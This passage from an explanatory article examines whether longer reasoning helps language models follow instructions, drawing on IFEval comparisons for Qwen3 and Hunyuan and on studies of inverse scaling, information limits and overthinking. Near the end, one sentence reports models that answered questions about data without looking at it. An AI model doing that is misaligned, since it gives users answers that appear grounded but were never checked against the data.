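| Qwen3 8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | +1.66 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| Hunyuan 4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
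| Hunyuan 7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | +1.48 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

These changes are much smaller than most of those with prompted reasoning. Three of the four Hunyuan models improved, while every Qwen3 model got worse, but no model's change is clearly different from zero. Qwen3 1.7B, which lost the most, passed about 45 prompts only with thinking and about 64 only without it, so the margin of error on its 3.5-point loss is almost 4 points.

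The number of prompts that changed is more striking, at 10% to 20% for Qwen3 and 19% to 24% for Hunyuan. Almost any small change to a prompt can alter some answers, so part of this turnover may have nothing to do with reasoning. To find out whether the rest followed a pattern, Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into three groups:

- Planning (5 types) covers constraints that require counting or coordination across the whole answer, such as a word count or the frequency of a letter.
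- Precision (9 types) covers constraints on exact form that one wrong token can break, such as avoiding commas, using only lowercase or ending with a set phrase.
- Neutral (11 types) covers the rest.

Across the Qwen3 models, thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on planning constraints and lowered it by 8.5 points on precision constraints. This difference shows little by itself, because Senthil Kumar created the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results and classified a constraint type as precision only if thinking had consistently made Qwen3 worse at it.

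The Hunyuan results are a fairer test because the groups were already fixed. All four models improved on planning constraints, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and got worse on precision constraints, by 5.3 to 9.6 points. This is good evidence that the pattern is real, though both families answered the same 541 prompts. The boundaries of the groups are less certain. Qwen3 did worse with thinking at putting the answer in quotation marks, which is a precision constraint, yet Li and colleagues list it among the things reasoning helps with.

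### Do longer answers explain the losses?

A longer answer has more places for a stray comma or capital letter. With thinking on, the average Qwen3 answer was 11 to 67 words longer, not counting the reasoning. The median answer got slightly shorter for every model except the smallest, so the averages rose because a minority of answers got much longer.

Senthil Kumar therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of answers with similar lengths:

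| Maximum difference in length | Pairs kept (%) | Planning | Precision | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| 30% | 58 | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 43 | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 24 | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

Matching answers by length removed about three quarters of the loss on precision constraints but little of the gain on planning constraints. This is consistent with length causing most of the loss, but doesn't prove it. Answers of similar length are probably also similar in other ways, so the matched pairs may be those that thinking changed least. A failure can also change the length, as when a model is told to repeat the prompt and doesn't.

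Another experiment suggests that the switch affects some answers before any reasoning begins. Senthil Kumar recorded a model's activations while it read the prompt in the mode that had passed, copied the activations of one component in one layer into the mode that had failed, and generated a new answer. For 52% of the precision failures and 31% of the planning failures, at least one such copy repaired the answer. If a change made while the model reads the prompt can repair so many answers, long reasoning can't be the whole explanation. However, some copies may have worked by making the model reason differently, or less.

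### When extra steps amplify an error

*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) shows mathematically how training data can determine whether extra steps help. The paper's model receives pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule and must estimate the rule's weights. It is trained to do this in one step. At test time, it produces a series of estimates, each based on the last, as a stand-in for a chain of thought.

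Each direction in the input data represents a skill. For a single skill, the result simplifies to

error after k steps = (1 − s / g)ᵏ · initial error

where s is the skill's strength in the test task and g is roughly its strength in the training data. If s is half of g, each step halves the error, and about 6% remains after four steps. If s is three times g, the factor is −2. Each step overshoots and doubles the size of the error, which is 16 times the original after four steps. It follows that extra steps help when s is less than twice g and harm when it is more.

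This analysis explains precisely how more computation can worsen performance on an unfamiliar task. It assumes a linear rule without noise, a model with a single simplified attention layer, and many examples in the test prompt. Javanmard and colleagues found the same pattern in a small GPT-2 model trained on this kind of problem. However, a chain of thought in words needn't follow the formula, because the model can detect a mistake and start again.

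They also tested language models on finding greatest common divisors. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on that task and another on the roots of polynomials, a skill that doesn't transfer to it. The table shows accuracy on greatest common divisors by the length of the model's reasoning:

| Model | Under 1,000 characters (%) | 1,000 to 2,000 characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.4 | 27.2 |
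| Trained on divisors | 75.0 | 38.4 |
| Trained on polynomials | 29.0 | 20.8 |

Javanmard and colleagues take the last row as confirmation that longer reasoning harms a model without the right training. But each model reasoned longer on some questions than on others, and models tend to reason longer on harder questions. Even the model with the right training did much worse in the second column. The results show that training on the wrong skill hurt, but showing that longer reasoning hurt would require the same model to answer the same questions with different lengths of reasoning.

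### What a fixed model cannot work out

Reasoning also has a limit that doesn't depend on how well the model does it. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, apply a standard result from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, M the trained model, T everything it writes while reasoning, and R its final answer. Then

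I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where I(A; R | c) measures how much R reveals about A to someone who already knows the question. The model's reasoning comes only from the model and the question, so it can't reveal more about the answer than they do. For example, if a model never learned a person's birthday and has no way to infer it, its final answer will be little better than a guess among 365 dates, however long it reasons.

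The argument assumes that the model has no search tool or other outside source, and that its weights stay fixed. To turn the inequality into a limit on accuracy, Zhao and colleagues also assume that every candidate answer is equally likely given the question and that other facts don't help, which is true of few real questions. Reasoning can still help with a stated constraint, because the constraint is in the prompt, but the limit does apply to the unstated conventions of an unfamiliar dataset.

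In tests of 14 reasoning models on factual questions, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. It often led to more wrong answers because the models declined fewer questions. On the SimpleQA benchmark, gpt-oss-20b's rate of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points from low to high reasoning effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. On a different benchmark, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it had a search tool, but nearly 20 times as much reasoning did not change its accuracy without the tool.

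Reasoning can help a model draw conclusions that follow from what it knows. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash invented facts and tested it on their consequences. A model that has learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded should conclude that dogs are warm-blooded, but fine-tuned models often fail to do this when the two facts come from separate documents.

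Chaudhry and colleagues first showed the model a few examples of useful reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On deductions that combine two facts, the model did much better than versions trained without reasoning and came close to a model with all the documents in its prompt. The improvement carried over to a second set of facts that wasn't used in the reinforcement learning. Adding worked-out consequences to the training data, the usual alternative, didn't help with the second set at all.

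This is some of the best evidence that reasoning can help under a shift, but the shift was mild because the second set had the same structure and kinds of question. The model also needed training in how to search its own knowledge. Even then, it was poor at simple reversals, such as naming the person who fits a description after learning only to go from names to descriptions. It could solve some by recalling names one by one and checking each description, but it often missed the right name.

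### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. In the simplest task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning budget grew. When the distraction was snippets of Python code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning.

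Familiar wording caused a related error. One question mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it instead of counting the rooms. Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Eight or 16 solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

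Gema and colleagues also sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. On logic puzzles with many clues, the longer answers were less accurate. This pattern was much less consistent when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Models tend to write more when their reasoning goes wrong, so the extra length may be a result of errors rather than their cause. The experiments with set budgets are better evidence of whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers designed the tasks to provoke it and found no decline on standard arithmetic tests.

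A model can also reach the right answer and then change it to a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut each chain of thought after every step and made the model answer at that point. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, the model VL-Rethinker scored 70.5% without reasoning and 73.0% with it. It would have scored 84.9% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer.

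Stopping the reasoning when the model reaches the correct answer requires already knowing that answer, and every extra stopping point gives the model another chance to be right by luck. Lucky answers should be more common on multiple-choice questions, but the models lost a correct answer on 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. Most instruction-following tasks are free-form. Existing methods for stopping early shortened the reasoning but did not prevent these losses.

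Forcing a model to keep reasoning is no more reliable. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, added the word "Wait" each time a model tried to finish a competition mathematics problem. Models mostly repeated their answers, and some alternated between right and wrong ones. Cutting the reasoning short lowered accuracy, so longer reasoning can look beneficial merely because the shorter version was incomplete. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation helps when it explores different relevant approaches and there is a reliable way to judge them.

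### Do the harms persist in the strongest models?

There appears to be no published comparison of the leading models of late 2026 on IFEval or IFBench with reasoning on and off. On related tasks, models mostly do better when they reason more, but some of the failures remain.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing instruction following. It gives the model conflicting instructions, and the model must obey the one with the highest authority. GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% without reasoning and 60.9% at high reasoning effort. Two Claude models scored lower at low effort than with reasoning off, then recovered at higher settings. With the reasoning mode off, they still reasoned through the conflicts in the visible answer, but they stopped doing so at low effort.

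More reasoning doesn't remove a model's sensitivity to wording. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy on logic problems was 20.6 points higher with low reasoning effort than with no reasoning. But on the longest problems, even with high effort, it solved 94% of the originals and only 65% of equivalent versions.

The effect of reasoning can also differ between successive models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied models that often answered questions about data without looking at it. Reasoning stopped GPT-5.4 from doing this, but GPT-5.5 kept doing it at every level of reasoning effort. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a November test of scientific judgement, found that scores for the Claude 5.5 models rose steeply with more reasoning, while those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored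 low.

Two of the three best IFBench scores listed by Artificial Analysis came from models using reasoning, Grok 4.3 at medium effort and the reasoning version of Grok 4.20. Models can evidently follow unusual constraints well while using reasoning, but it is unknown whether reasoning contributed to these scores without results for the same models with reasoning off.
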